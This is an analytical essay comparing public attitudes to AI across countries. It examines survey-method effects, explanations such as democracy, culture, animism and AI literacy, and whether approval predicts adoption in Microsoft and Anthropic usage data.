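People who have never heard of AI neither approve of it nor resist it, so how researchers count them can change which countries look most favourable, as figures from Flanders and Nungsari show. Their data cover 40,960 respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. Of these respondents, 47 percent called AI good for humanity, 35 percent called it bad, 12 percent had not heard of it, and most of the rest did not know. Among those who called it either good or bad, 57.4 percent were favourable.

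Their three groups of countries differ in how many people could give a verdict at all. The group they call "religious-traditional" (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) is the most favourable among evaluators, with 65.7 percent against 61.0 in the "secular-emancipative" group, which includes Japan, Sweden and the United States. But only 82.5 percent of people in the religious-traditional group were able to evaluate AI, compared with 94.2 percent in the secular one. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough figure for approval among everyone:

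- religious-traditional: 0.657 × 0.825 = 0.54
- secular-emancipative: 0.610 × 0.942 = 0.57

The order reverses. The same multiplication gives about 50 percent for the third, mixed group, which includes Kenya and Peru and stays last.

These products are approximate, because multiplying two averages is not the same as averaging the products for each country. Suppose a group has two countries. In the first, everyone has heard of AI and 50 percent like it. In the second, half have heard of it, and 90 percent of those like it. The averages are 75 and 70 percent, which multiply to 52.5 percent, but true approval is 50 percent in one country and 45 in the other, an average of 47.5. In addition, interviewers in Morocco and Singapore recorded nobody as unaware of AI, which probably reflects the questionnaire rather than universal knowledge, and the shares of people able to evaluate AI leave out those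 who answered "don't know". Errors of this kind could erase a lead of three points, so it is safer to say that the two groups approve of AI about equally.

For the question of resistance, the more useful number is the share who call AI bad. The same method gives these estimates:

| Group | Good for humanity | Bad for humanity | Had not heard of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | 54% | 28% | 18% |
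| Mixed | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Secular-emancipative | 57% | 37% | 6% |

When surveys cover the whole population, the four religious-traditional countries no longer show higher approval than the others, but they still have fewer critics. In the mixed group, which includes most of the African and all of the Latin American countries in the data, critics are as common as in the group that contains Sweden and the United States.

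Many people also give an opinion about AI without having heard of it before being asked. In Pew's survey, 49 percent of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI, yet only 10 percent did not say how it made them feel. So at least 39 percent reported feelings about something an interviewer had just described to them, as did at least 38 percent of Indonesians. These answers may reflect a general attitude to new machines, but there is little reason to expect them to last.

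Another example is that 89 percent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI. Only 46 percent had heard even a little about AI, so at least 43 percent of Indians trusted India to regulate something they did not report having heard of. Presumably they were expressing confidence in their country. Only 27 percent trusted China to regulate AI, so respondents weren't simply agreeing with everything the interviewer put to them.

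How much people have heard about AI depends mostly on their country's income. Pew Research Center found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per head and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI. That share ranged from 12 percent in Kenya to 53 percent in Japan.

### Who distrusts AI within a country

Attitudes to AI differ widely within countries, and some of these differences help explain why online panels report such favourable views. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, adults over 50 were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. People with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the countries, as were people who go online less often in many of them. The gap by internet use was widest in Greece, where 20 percent of those who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52 percent of everyone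 else. In many countries, attitudes also varied with how much people had heard about AI. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot, 39 percent were mainly excited, twice the share among those who had heard a little.

Similarly, in the 2021 World Risk Poll, 44 percent of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28 percent of those without. In the 2019 poll, according to The Next Web, over 40 percent of construction, manufacturing and service workers expected AI to mostly cause harm, while business executives and senior officials were the most optimistic group. In 16 countries, including Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Vietnam and Morocco, people who had experienced discrimination were at least 10 percentage points more likely than others to expect harm from AI.

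Religion has a less straightforward effect. Worldwide, among people who told Gallup that religion was important in their daily lives, 32 percent expected AI to mostly help and 34 percent expected harm. Among the less religious, 48 percent expected help and 21 percent expected harm. China explains some of this difference, because it is populous, secular and favourable to AI, which raises the figure for the non-religious. It can't explain all of it, because a similar difference appeared inside the United States, where 25 percent of religious people and 43 percent of the rest expected AI to help. Education does not explain it either. Among people with internet access and a post-secondary education, 47 percent of the religious and 64 percent of the others expected AI to help.

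Flanders and Nungsari's results suggest that religious countries are not the hardest for AI to enter, although devout people in a given country may well be warier of AI than their neighbours. Of the eleven types of respondent they identified, the least favourable was the "religious social traditionalists", among whom 49 percent of evaluators called AI good. The most favourable type was secular, at 62 percent. But three other religious types stood at 60 or 61 percent, above the highly secular and liberal "cosmopolitans" at 54 percent.

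Faith in science is a better predictor. Flanders and Nungsari trained statistical models to distinguish people who view AI favorably from those who view it unfavorably, using hundreds of their other survey answers. The most useful question asked whether science and technology are making the world better or worse. It ranked among the ten best predictors in at least some runs in all 24 countries, and in at least half the runs in 20 of them. Gender, the next most consistent predictor, ranked in the top ten in at least half the runs in only five countries. The link with views on science is not very surprising, since AI is a technology. It is also modest, since removing the question lowered the accuracy of the pooled model only from 0.77 to 0.75 (chance is 0.5).

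Optimism about science does not predict opinion of AI everywhere. In the secular group of countries, a person one standard deviation more optimistic about science than their compatriots was about 14 points more likely to call AI good. In the mixed group the difference was 8 points. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the association was slightly negative and too imprecise to distinguish from none. People there who like AI evidently have some other reason, and a government that promoted AI as scientific progress might not win over many who don't like it. These are all correlations from one question asked at one time.

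### Why online panels give a different picture

Online panels and whole-population surveys differ in at least four ways: who answers, what choices the questions offer, whether respondents tend to agree with any statement put to them, and what respondents know about AI.

Sampling matters most in poor countries. Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 21 countries for Google, including India and Nigeria, using its own online panels, partners' panels and "river sampling", which recruits people while they are browsing. In 2021, only 31 percent of people in Southern Asia and 29 percent in Eastern Africa had used the internet in the past month. Suppose that three in ten adults in a country are online, and that 60 percent of them like AI, compared with 35 percent of the others. A perfectly run online survey would show 60 percent approval, when the true figure is about 43 percent.

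But sampling cannot be the main explanation in South Korea, where Ipsos considers its sample representative. Ipsos found that 74 percent of people there were excited about AI products, while Pew found only 22 percent mainly excited. The wording of the questions must explain most of this difference. People could tell Ipsos that they were both excited and nervous, but Pew asked whether they were more excited or more concerned, and 61 percent of South Koreans said they were equally both. Together with the mainly excited, that makes 83 percent who were at least as excited as concerned, so the surveys don't really conflict.

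That reconciliation does not work for Indonesia and Germany. Ipsos found that twice as many Indonesians as Germans were excited about AI, but in Pew's survey 63 percent of Indonesians and 70 percent of Germans were at least as excited as concerned. The middle option cannot alone explain this difference. Ipsos's Indonesian sample was skewed, and the two surveys asked about different things. A German may dislike AI products and yet be equally excited and concerned about AI's spread through daily life.

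Removing the middle option from a survey question can also change how worried a country looks. When Pew surveyed Australians in 2025, 38 percent said they were equally concerned and excited. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), a poll by an Australian think tank, offered no middle option and asked whether the risks or the benefits were greater. In that poll, 64 percent chose the risks and only 2 percent gave neither answer. A poll that asked Indians or Nigerians the same question might find many more critics or many more admirers of AI than Pew did.

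Acquiescence bias especially distorts answers to agree-disagree questions. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people are excited about AI and half are nervous. If everyone in the first country answers candidly, a survey there will find 50 percent excited and 50 percent nervous. If 40 percent of people in the second country agree with any statement and the rest answer candidly, the survey will find 70 percent excited and 70 percent nervous, although opinion is the same in both countries. A question that asks whether AI will help or harm mostly avoids this problem because it has no statement to agree with.

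Acquiescence bias raises reported excitement and nervousness together. India's answers to Ipsos fit that pattern, but Indonesia and South Korea combined high excitement with fairly low nervousness. The bias may therefore exaggerate Indian enthusiasm without explaining Asian enthusiasm in general. In face-to-face interviews, people may also give the answer they think the interviewer wants. If Kenyans or Indians assumed that an interviewer with a tablet was in favour of technology, Pew's figures would overstate their liking for AI too.

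The fourth difference is how much respondents know about AI. Someone who has joined a survey panel has almost certainly heard of AI and has probably used it. A whole-population survey includes people who learn what AI is from the interviewer. They may skip the question, choose the middle answer or react to a word such as "robots".

The regional gap can also disappear when a survey asks only about danger. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports the share of young people in each country who call the dangers of AI "very serious". The share was highest in India and the United States, at 40 percent, followed by Indonesia and South Africa at 39. It was 13 percent in China and Italy, and 12 percent in Japan and Thailand. The high figures in India and Indonesia are notable because young people are the group most likely to be online and to like AI.

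### What is left of the gap

The evidence of low hostility to AI in East Asia is strong. Few people in Japan or South Korea were hostile in 2021 or in 2025, even though the questions were quite different, and both publics are well connected to the internet. The available evidence also suggests low hostility in China, where 13 percent expected harm in 2021, though some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a national priority to a stranger. Low hostility does not imply enthusiasm, however, as only 16 percent in Japan were mainly excited, about the same as in France and Germany.

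The gap disappears in Latin America. The region was the most pessimistic in the world in 2019 and leaned slightly towards expecting harm in 2021. In 2025, Brazil was about as concerned as Greece and Australia. Bolivia, Colombia, Guatemala and Peru belong to the least favourable of the three groups in the World Values Survey data. The optimism of Brazilians and Mexicans in online surveys seems to depend on who responds and which answers the question offers.

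It is unclear whether Africans are hostile to AI or welcome it, and good surveys support either view. Africans were the most distrustful of AI in 2021 but less concerned than most in 2025, and in Kenya half the population had not heard of it.

India and Indonesia still show less opposition than the United States when surveys cover whole populations. In Pew's survey, 19 percent of Indians and 32 percent of Indonesians were mainly concerned, compared with half of Americans. But Sweden's level is the same as Indonesia's, and India's is low partly because a quarter of Indians gave no answer. Another 39 percent of Indians felt equally excited and concerned, so most did not take a side on AI.

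## Studies of why attitudes differ, and whether the differences will last

People in Japan and South Korea are less hostile to AI than Americans are, but how long that will last depends on the reason for it. Most of the reasons researchers have proposed fall into four groups.

Attitudes toward AI may differ partly because cultures have different ideas about machines and selves. Someone who grew up with stories in which objects have spirits may find a talking machine less disturbing than someone who learned that only humans have minds. People may also accept AI because they trust the government and companies that introduce it, or because they are used to officials deciding things for them. Some may expect AI to make them richer, and others may like it because they are unfamiliar with it and have not yet seen it go wrong.

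| Explanation | What should happen as AI spreads |
|---|---|
| Cultural ideas | Differences between countries last, even through layoffs and scandals |
| Trust in institutions | Acceptance rises and falls with trust, so a scandal or a new government could end it |
| Expected economic gain | Acceptance lasts while people think they are gaining, and falls where AI costs them work |
| Unfamiliarity | Attitudes in different countries converge as people learn more |

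Low resistance would be a lasting cultural trait only if the first explanation is correct. The explanations are hard to separate because a Thai shopkeeper could like AI for all four reasons at once.

### Democracy and trust

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In *WEIRD?*, Howell (2025) tested which of these characteristics go with distrust of AI. Howell used Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous*, an online survey of 22,816 adults in 31 countries in May and June 2023. People in richer and more educated countries were less likely to say that they understood AI, trusted it or expected it to change their lives. People in Western and more democratic countries also had less positive views. In *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of the research, Howell calls a country's score on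 a democracy index the most reliable predictor.

Howell suggests that people in WEIRD societies rely on formal institutions when they deal with strangers, while people elsewhere rely more on family and friends. A German may therefore wait for a regulator to approve AI, while a Peruvian asks a cousin who uses it. If so, good regulation could close the gap by making Western publics more accepting. Howell also suggests that people with weak institutions may prefer a precise algorithm to a corrupt or inconsistent official, though they might change their minds if they learned that the same official controls the algorithm.

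These correlations between countries do not hold for individuals. Howell reports that within countries, people with more education and income generally trusted AI more. So the national pattern is no reason to expect an Indonesian who goes to university and gets a better job to turn against AI.

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, found a similar link with democracy in the 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed. Democracy scores alone accounted for 49 percent of the variation between countries in acceptance of AI. The link became much weaker when they controlled for national income, age, gender, education and people's reported knowledge of AI. With all these controls, a country five points higher on the ten-point democracy index scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, on scales of up to seven points. The estimate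 for trust itself was too imprecise to show whether any link remained.

Still, the link between democracy and acceptance held when the analysis excluded China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and when it used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. It also held after controlling for how individualist or collectivist a country is, which counts against one common cultural explanation. Controlling for democracy reduced the difference in attitudes between emerging and advanced economies by 35 to 40 percent. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque decisions may get used to them, and so mind an opaque algorithm less.

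Both studies rely on online panels, which tend to overrepresent educated city dwellers in poorer countries. Many poorer countries are less democratic, so part of the link may come from who answers the surveys. But Kiss and Rosa-García cite a survey of 4,004 people in eight European countries, where this problem should be smaller. People in Europe's "flawed" democracies were more positive about AI than people in its full democracies, although their trust in AI solutions was no higher.

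If weak democracy really does make people more accepting of AI, low resistance could last for decades without being cultural, because regimes can last that long. But it might end when the regime does.

### Expected gain

The evidence on expected gain is thinner. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, based on a survey of 30 countries, notes that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks". This fits India, where people in the 2026 Ipsos survey were both more excited about AI than Americans and more hopeful about its effect on the economy. It does not fit Japan, where people were more excited than Americans but no more hopeful, or South Korea, where most people were excited but few expected a better job market. Excitement could also raise expectations, since someone who enjoys using a chatbot may come to expect good things of AI in general.

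If people in poorer countries accept AI because they hope to gain from it, that acceptance could be fragile. Restless Development surveyed young people, mostly in Africa and South Asia, and found that far more expected AI to improve their job prospects than had earned anything directly from it. In China, older people also remember mass layoffs at state-owned firms.

### What people know about AI

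Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. One might expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company whether they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI or at those who knew less, all 36 chose those who knew more.

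Their comparison of 27 countries combined an Ipsos survey from late 2021 with an index of each country's AI talent. They measured receptivity to AI as the average share of people who agreed with four favourable statements about it. A country with twice the talent score of another was, on average, about 6 points less receptive, or just under 4 points after they controlled for human development, which combines income, education and life expectancy. But the talent index is a poor measure of what the public knows. It counts things like people with AI job titles and activity on programming sites, and a country can have thousands of machine-learning engineers while most of its people know nothing about AI.

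The other six studies tested individuals' knowledge, so they are better evidence about knowledge itself, but they do not compare countries. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, and those with lower scores said they would let a chatbot write more of their assignments. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people who knew less were more likely to prefer AI to a human for various tasks, partly because AI seemed magical to them.

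In an experiment from the last study, Tully and colleagues randomly assigned 1,006 people to consider either tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotion or humour, or tasks that don't, such as calculation. People who knew less about AI were keener to use it for the first kind of task, while people who knew more were keener to use it for the second. The experiment shows that the type of task matters. It didn't teach anyone about AI, so it doesn't show that doing so changes people's minds.

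People with lower AI literacy in the study by Tully and colleagues were also more afraid of AI's effect on humanity and thought it less capable. Someone can worry that AI will harm humanity and still want to use it, for example to write an essay. These results may therefore be consistent with those of Poushter and colleagues, who found more concern about AI among people with less education and those who use the internet less.

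Learning more about AI could therefore make people either more or less favourable to it. If Kenyans learn more, they may become less afraid of AI in general and keener to use it for bookkeeping, but less keen to use it as a counsellor. Unfamiliarity with AI is not by itself a good reason to predict a backlash.

### Fear of AI in six occupations

In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each country through an online panel. Participants rated how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist needs each of eight qualities, such as warmth, fairness and imagination. They then rated how much of each quality AI could have at its full potential, and how afraid they were of AI in each occupation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

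Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at over 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at under 53. All of these countries except the United States are outside the West, and neither group has a common religion, level of income or political system. The differences between countries were much larger than would be expected by chance. But the most and least feared roles for AI were similar across countries. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20, and AI journalists the least or second least feared in 17.

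Dong and colleagues expected people to fear AI in a job when they thought it lacked the qualities the job requires. Individuals did show this pattern. Their fear was about one point lower for each additional required quality they thought AI could match, but the model accounted for only 0.4 percent of the variation between individuals. It accounted for 40 percent of the variation in national averages, though part of that came from differences between occupations. People everywhere fear AI judges more than AI journalists, for example. When the model allowed for such differences, the figure fell to 15 percent. The pattern did not appear in China, Japan or Turkey, the three least fearful countries.

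The researchers also checked whether fear was related to GDP, the rule of law, religiosity, individualism and several other cultural measures. None correlated significantly with fear of AI in any of the six occupations. With only 20 countries, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.44 to be significant, so this test would miss a moderate effect. Still, the results make it unlikely that any one of these measures explains most of the differences in fear. They don't contradict Howell's results, because fear is not simply the opposite of trust. Indians, for example, are among the most excited about AI and the most afraid of it.

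### Control and connection

A more specific cultural explanation concerns ideas about the self. Some psychologists distinguish two models. In the independent model, common among European Americans, a person acts on the environment. In the interdependent model, common in China, the person is part of the environment and adjusts to it. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues proposed that these models also shape what people want from machines.

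Each of the 348 respondents read about one of six imagined future systems, such as an AI that manages the home or monitors wildlife. They rated how important it was to control the system and to feel connected with it, then chose one description of an ideal AI from each of nine pairs.

| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control, from 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
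| Importance of connection, from 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want AI to have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Want AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want AI to deal with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Some of these differences are large, and they remained after Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The African American results help to separate culture from nationality, since both American groups live under the same national institutions, although the two groups may not trust those institutions equally.

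The study does not show that ideas about the self cause the differences. Ge and colleagues measured those ideas in a separate pilot study with other participants, so they could not check whether the people who saw themselves as most interdependent were also the ones who wanted connection with AI. The Chinese participants were recruited in Beijing, 70 percent of them were men, and they were younger than the Americans.

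It is also unclear what these preferences imply for resistance. The Chinese respondents still rated control as fairly important. Someone could want a warm, autonomous assistant at home and still hate an algorithm that cuts their wages. People who hope to connect with AI might even resent an impersonal system more than people who never expected warmth from it.

### Do animism and Buddhism make East Asians accept machines?

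A popular explanation for East Asian attitudes is religious. Shinto holds that spirits can live in natural things and objects, and some Buddhist traditions hold that mountains and rivers can attain Buddhahood. In this account, Western religion and philosophy separate humans more sharply from everything else. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots*, a review of psychological research, suggests that animist traditions and greater exposure to robots may both explain why East Asians are more comfortable with machines.

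Many writers assume an explanation like this without testing it. Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, attributes Japan's positive view of AI mainly to the place of robots in everyday life, but the paper is a literature review with no new data on attitudes. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* reports that Chinese participants saw a service robot as more humanlike than Americans did, and explains the difference by citing earlier findings that Chinese people are more animist.

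The religious explanation requires that the tradition leave people with animist beliefs, that those beliefs make them see humanlike qualities in machines, and that seeing such qualities make them accept machines. Two studies of social chatbots, which people talk to for company, tested most of these steps.

The first study surveyed students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent. Both groups expected to enjoy talking to a friend more than to a chatbot, but the difference was much smaller among the East Asian students. Yet the groups did not differ in animist belief. East Asian students were more inclined to attribute human qualities to things in general, but this did not significantly explain their attitude to chatbots. Only one question, about whether robots are conscious, helped to explain it, and the researchers picked out that question afterwards.

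The second study compared 360 American, 314 Chinese and 310 Japanese adults. Chinese participants expected to enjoy a chat with a chatbot more than one with a stranger, while Americans expected the reverse. In an experiment, everyone read the same friendly conversation, but a random half were told that one of the partners was a chatbot. Americans who were told this approved of the conversation clearly less, while it made no significant difference among Chinese participants. Japanese participants reacted much as Americans did, but found the conversation more unnerving than Americans did whether or not they were told it involved a chatbot.

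In this study, Chinese and Japanese participants scored higher on animism and were more likely to attribute human qualities to technology. That tendency partly accounted for how much more they expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot. Animism was a less consistent predictor. The experiment varied only the label, so these links with belief are only correlations.

Social media discussions also suggest that Chinese people are warmer towards conversational AI than Americans are. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* analyses about a million of them and finds that Chinese users were generally positive and treated the systems as a source of pleasure, while American users were more ambivalent and interested in what the systems could do. The difference is therefore less likely to come only from how people fill in questionnaires.

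But religion explains differences between whole countries poorly. People in Japan were much less excited about AI than people in China in the 2026 Ipsos survey, although by this explanation Japan, where Shinto shrines are common, should be at least as keen. Excitement in mostly Muslim Indonesia was almost the same as in mostly Buddhist Thailand. Turkey, also mostly Muslim, was among the three least fearful countries in the survey by Dong and colleagues.

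India does not fit the idea that people who attribute human qualities to machines fear AI less. *Imagining Others' Minds*, a paper on children's role play, cites research in which adults in both China and India attributed human qualities to non-human things more than Americans did. Yet fear of AI was among the lowest in China and among the highest in India. Perhaps seeing a mind in a machine makes some people enjoy its company more and others feel more threatened by it.

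More than one cultural trait could affect attitudes to machines. *Impact of cultural tightness on consumers' preference for anthropomorphic AI services* draws on more than 12,000 product reviews and four experiments. It finds that people in "tight" cultures, which have strict social norms, are less keen on humanlike AI services because they feel more anxious about social interaction. Researchers usually class Japan, South Korea and China as fairly tight, so this trait should make people there warier of humanlike AI.

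There is decent evidence that people in China are more open to AI companionship, and some evidence that seeing human qualities in technology contributes to this. There is little evidence that religious tradition is the ultimate cause, or that it would make anyone accept AI that replaces them at work.

### Signs of change

Even real cultural differences can fade within a generation. Among students of East Asian descent in the Canadian study, those born in Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot less than those born elsewhere did. The difference was small, and families who emigrated earlier may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the attitude depends partly on where someone grows up.

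National opinion can also change faster than traditions do. The sharp fall in optimism that Gillespie and colleagues found in Brazil and India took only two years, and neither country's religion or ideas about the self changed in that time.

On the other hand, Ipsos (2026) reports that overall attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT appeared. That period is too short to show that the attitudes are permanent, and few of the people surveyed had yet lost a job to AI. All four explanations are compatible with stable attitudes while people's experience of AI remains fairly mild.

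Experiments could distinguish between the explanations better than another comparison of countries could. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Only 12.4 percent of the publications used survey experiments. Of all 251 publications, 28.3 percent covered the United States, 8.4 percent covered China and 5.6 percent covered India. The experiments described above changed the label on a conversation or the type of task, but did not give people news about layoffs or AI errors.

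To test why acceptance of AI differs between countries, researchers could tell a random half of their respondents in Jakarta, Nairobi and Chicago about a local company that had replaced its staff with AI. In each city, they could also tell a random half of that group that the government had promised to compensate the workers. If people accept AI because they expect to gain from it, news of the layoffs should reduce acceptance most among those who had hoped to profit. If acceptance depends on trust in institutions, the promise should raise it most where people believe their government. If neither message changed acceptance much in Jakarta, even among people who expected to lose their own jobs to AI, that would be some of the first good evidence of a lasting cultural difference.

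## Records of use: whether approval goes with faster adoption

So far, people have tended to use AI less in the countries that like it more, the opposite of what would be expected if approval led to faster adoption. The table's first two columns of figures come from Ipsos' online survey of March 2026. The third comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the first three months of the year. The income groups are the World Bank's.

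| Country | Excited | Nervous | Used generative AI | Income group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | 63.4% | High |
| France | 33% | 49% | 47.8% | High |
| South Korea | 74% | 40% | 37.1% | High |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 31.3% | High |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | 22.5% | High |
| Brazil | 52% | 41% | 19.1% | Upper middle |
| India | 79% | 63% | 17.6% | Lower middle |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | 12.4% | Upper middle |

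Across all 32 countries in the Ipsos survey, AI use tends to be lower where excitement is higher, with a correlation of about −0.59. Surveys of whole populations don't support the idea that approval speeds adoption either. In Pew's 2025 survey, Canadians were more than twice as likely as Indians to be mainly concerned about AI, yet they are more than twice as likely to use it.

Countries that are more excited about AI tend to use it less, probably because most of them are poorer rather than because excitement discourages use. AI use averages 38 percent in the 20 high-income countries and 19 percent in the other 12, while excitement averages 42 percent in the high-income group and 67 percent in the poorer one.

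Comparing countries within each income group removes much of this effect. Among the 20 high-income countries, the correlation between excitement and use is only 0.1, and it turns slightly negative without Singapore. Among the other 12 it is about −0.5, but with so few countries that could easily be chance. Neither result is evidence that approval raises use after accounting for income.

### What the figures count

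Microsoft starts from anonymised records of activity on its own products and scales them up to each country's population, adjusting for internet access and for the market shares of different devices and operating systems. The measure counts someone who asks a chatbot one question in three months the same as someone who works with one all day. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), it covers only selected AI websites and apps, not AI features inside other software, such as office programs and company systems.

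Where Microsoft has too little data on a country, it uses the regional average, so twelve West African countries, including Niger, Ghana and Nigeria, all have exactly 10.1 percent. Nigeria is often used as an example of African enthusiasm, but its true figure presumably lies somewhere between 10.1 percent and the implausible 92 percent in the online survey by Gillespie and colleagues.

The figure for China is also doubtful. Microsoft puts use there at 16.4 percent, up 0.1 points in a quarter, the smallest rise of any country in its table. Yet 90 percent of employed Chinese respondents told Ipsos that AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year. Ipsos's Chinese sample is skewed, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. Our World in Data warns that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is limited, so the estimate probably misses many people who use Chinese apps. Microsoft's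 data does include some use of Chinese models elsewhere. The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* uses it to report that China's DeepSeek was gaining ground in Africa in late 2025.

Anthropic publishes figures for its own model, Claude, which it does not offer in China. Its usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 1 percent of the people and 2 percent of the use would score 2. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The index measures the amount of use, not the number of users, so a few thousand programmers who work with Claude all day can raise a small country's score considerably.

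A country with low use per person can still have high total use. According to Anthropic, the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea use Claude most overall. India could therefore become one of the world's most important markets for AI even if most Indians never use it.

### Income, connections and skills

Income is the best-documented predictor of use. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per head tended to score 0.7 percent higher on its usage index. If that relationship held at all income levels, people in a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much. Anthropic notes that the countries with the highest scores generally have good internet connections and many office workers.

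*Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), a World Bank paper, cites research by Liu and Wang with similar results. They found that AI uptake is strongly correlated with income, digital infrastructure and education. Uptake was also higher in countries where people speak English well and in those that specialise in services they can sell online. Middle-income countries used generative AI more than the size of their economies would suggest, while low-income countries were barely represented.

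Microsoft's comparison of the Global North and South gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from access:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

About 31 percent of internet users in the North and 23 percent in the South use AI. If the South had the same share of people online as the North, and 23 percent of them used AI, 21 percent of its population would use AI. That would close nearly half of the gap between the shares of all people who use AI in the two regions. If all AI users have basic digital skills, 39 percent of people with those skills use AI in the North and 32 percent in the South, a smaller gap than among internet users.

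This calculation probably slightly overstates the importance of access. Microsoft uses internet access to produce its estimates, so part of the link between access and use is built into them. People who are still offline may be older or poorer than those online, and less interested in AI once connected. Still, a large part of the low use in poor countries is not due to cultural resistance.

The gap in use between North and South is also growing, from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026. It reached 12.6 points in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). This fits poorly with the view that favourable public opinion is already putting countries ahead of a reluctant West. In proportional terms, however, use grew at similar rates between the first half of 2025 and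 early 2026, by 20 percent in the North and 18 percent in the South, and twelve of the fifteen fastest-growing countries were in Asia.

### Similar incomes, different use

Japan is the hardest country to explain by attitudes alone. It is rich and well connected, and fewer people there are nervous about AI than almost anywhere else in the Ipsos survey. Yet in early 2026 Japanese people used AI less than Americans did, and about as much as South Africans. Japan was also prepared for AI. Mandon found that it was among the rich countries that scored higher than the complexity of their economies would predict on an International Monetary Fund index of AI readiness, which covers infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.

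Microsoft thinks language was part of what slowed adoption in Japan. On a standard knowledge test, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, got about 50 percent of questions right in Japanese and 70 percent in English. By 2025, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within 2 points of each other on a harder version of the test. Over the same period, models' scores on Japanese professional exams rose from about 51 percent to over 90 percent. Use in Japan rose from 16.7 percent in the first half of 2025 to 22.5 percent in early 2026, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) gives 24.7 percent for the second quarter. Use in South Korea grew even faster, from 25.9 percent to 37.1 percent and then to 40.6 percent. Microsoft links part of that rise to the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

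If that is right, many Japanese were slow to use AI because it worked badly for them, and they started using it as it improved. But the timing is weak evidence, since the models got better at almost everything at once. Microsoft also sells AI products, so it has reason to credit better models. And language can't explain why use was already much higher in South Korea than in Japan before GPT-5.

How well people understand AI may also affect adoption. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 48 percent of Japanese respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 75 percent of South Koreans. Japan's low figure may partly reflect modesty, but it may also reflect indifference. A Tokyo accountant who isn't afraid of chatbots may see no reason to change how she works. Such indifference could slow adoption as much as cultural resistance.

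France is the opposite of Japan, with few people excited about AI but nearly half using it. AI use is also more common in Canada and Australia, the two most nervous countries in the Ipsos survey, than in the United States. Nervousness has not kept people in rich countries from using chatbots. Among the 20 high-income countries, use tends to be slightly higher where more people are nervous, with a correlation of about 0.4. One reason may be that the nervous countries are mostly English-speaking, and AI has worked best in English. Another may be that using AI makes people nervous about it.

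Thailand's low use of AI is hard to explain by either income or attitudes. Vietnam is poorer and its people are also positive about AI, but 26.5 percent of them use it, more than twice the Thai share. Measurement error could explain some of this difference, because Microsoft estimates use from activity on its own products, which is difficult where many people go online only by phone.

Changes over time do not show approval driving use either. Ipsos found that excitement fell by 7 points in France and 8 in Britain between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Over roughly the same period, use rose by 7 points in France and 6 in Britain. Both rose in South Korea, but use went up in every country Ipsos surveyed, including the many where excitement declined.

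### Using AI without trusting it

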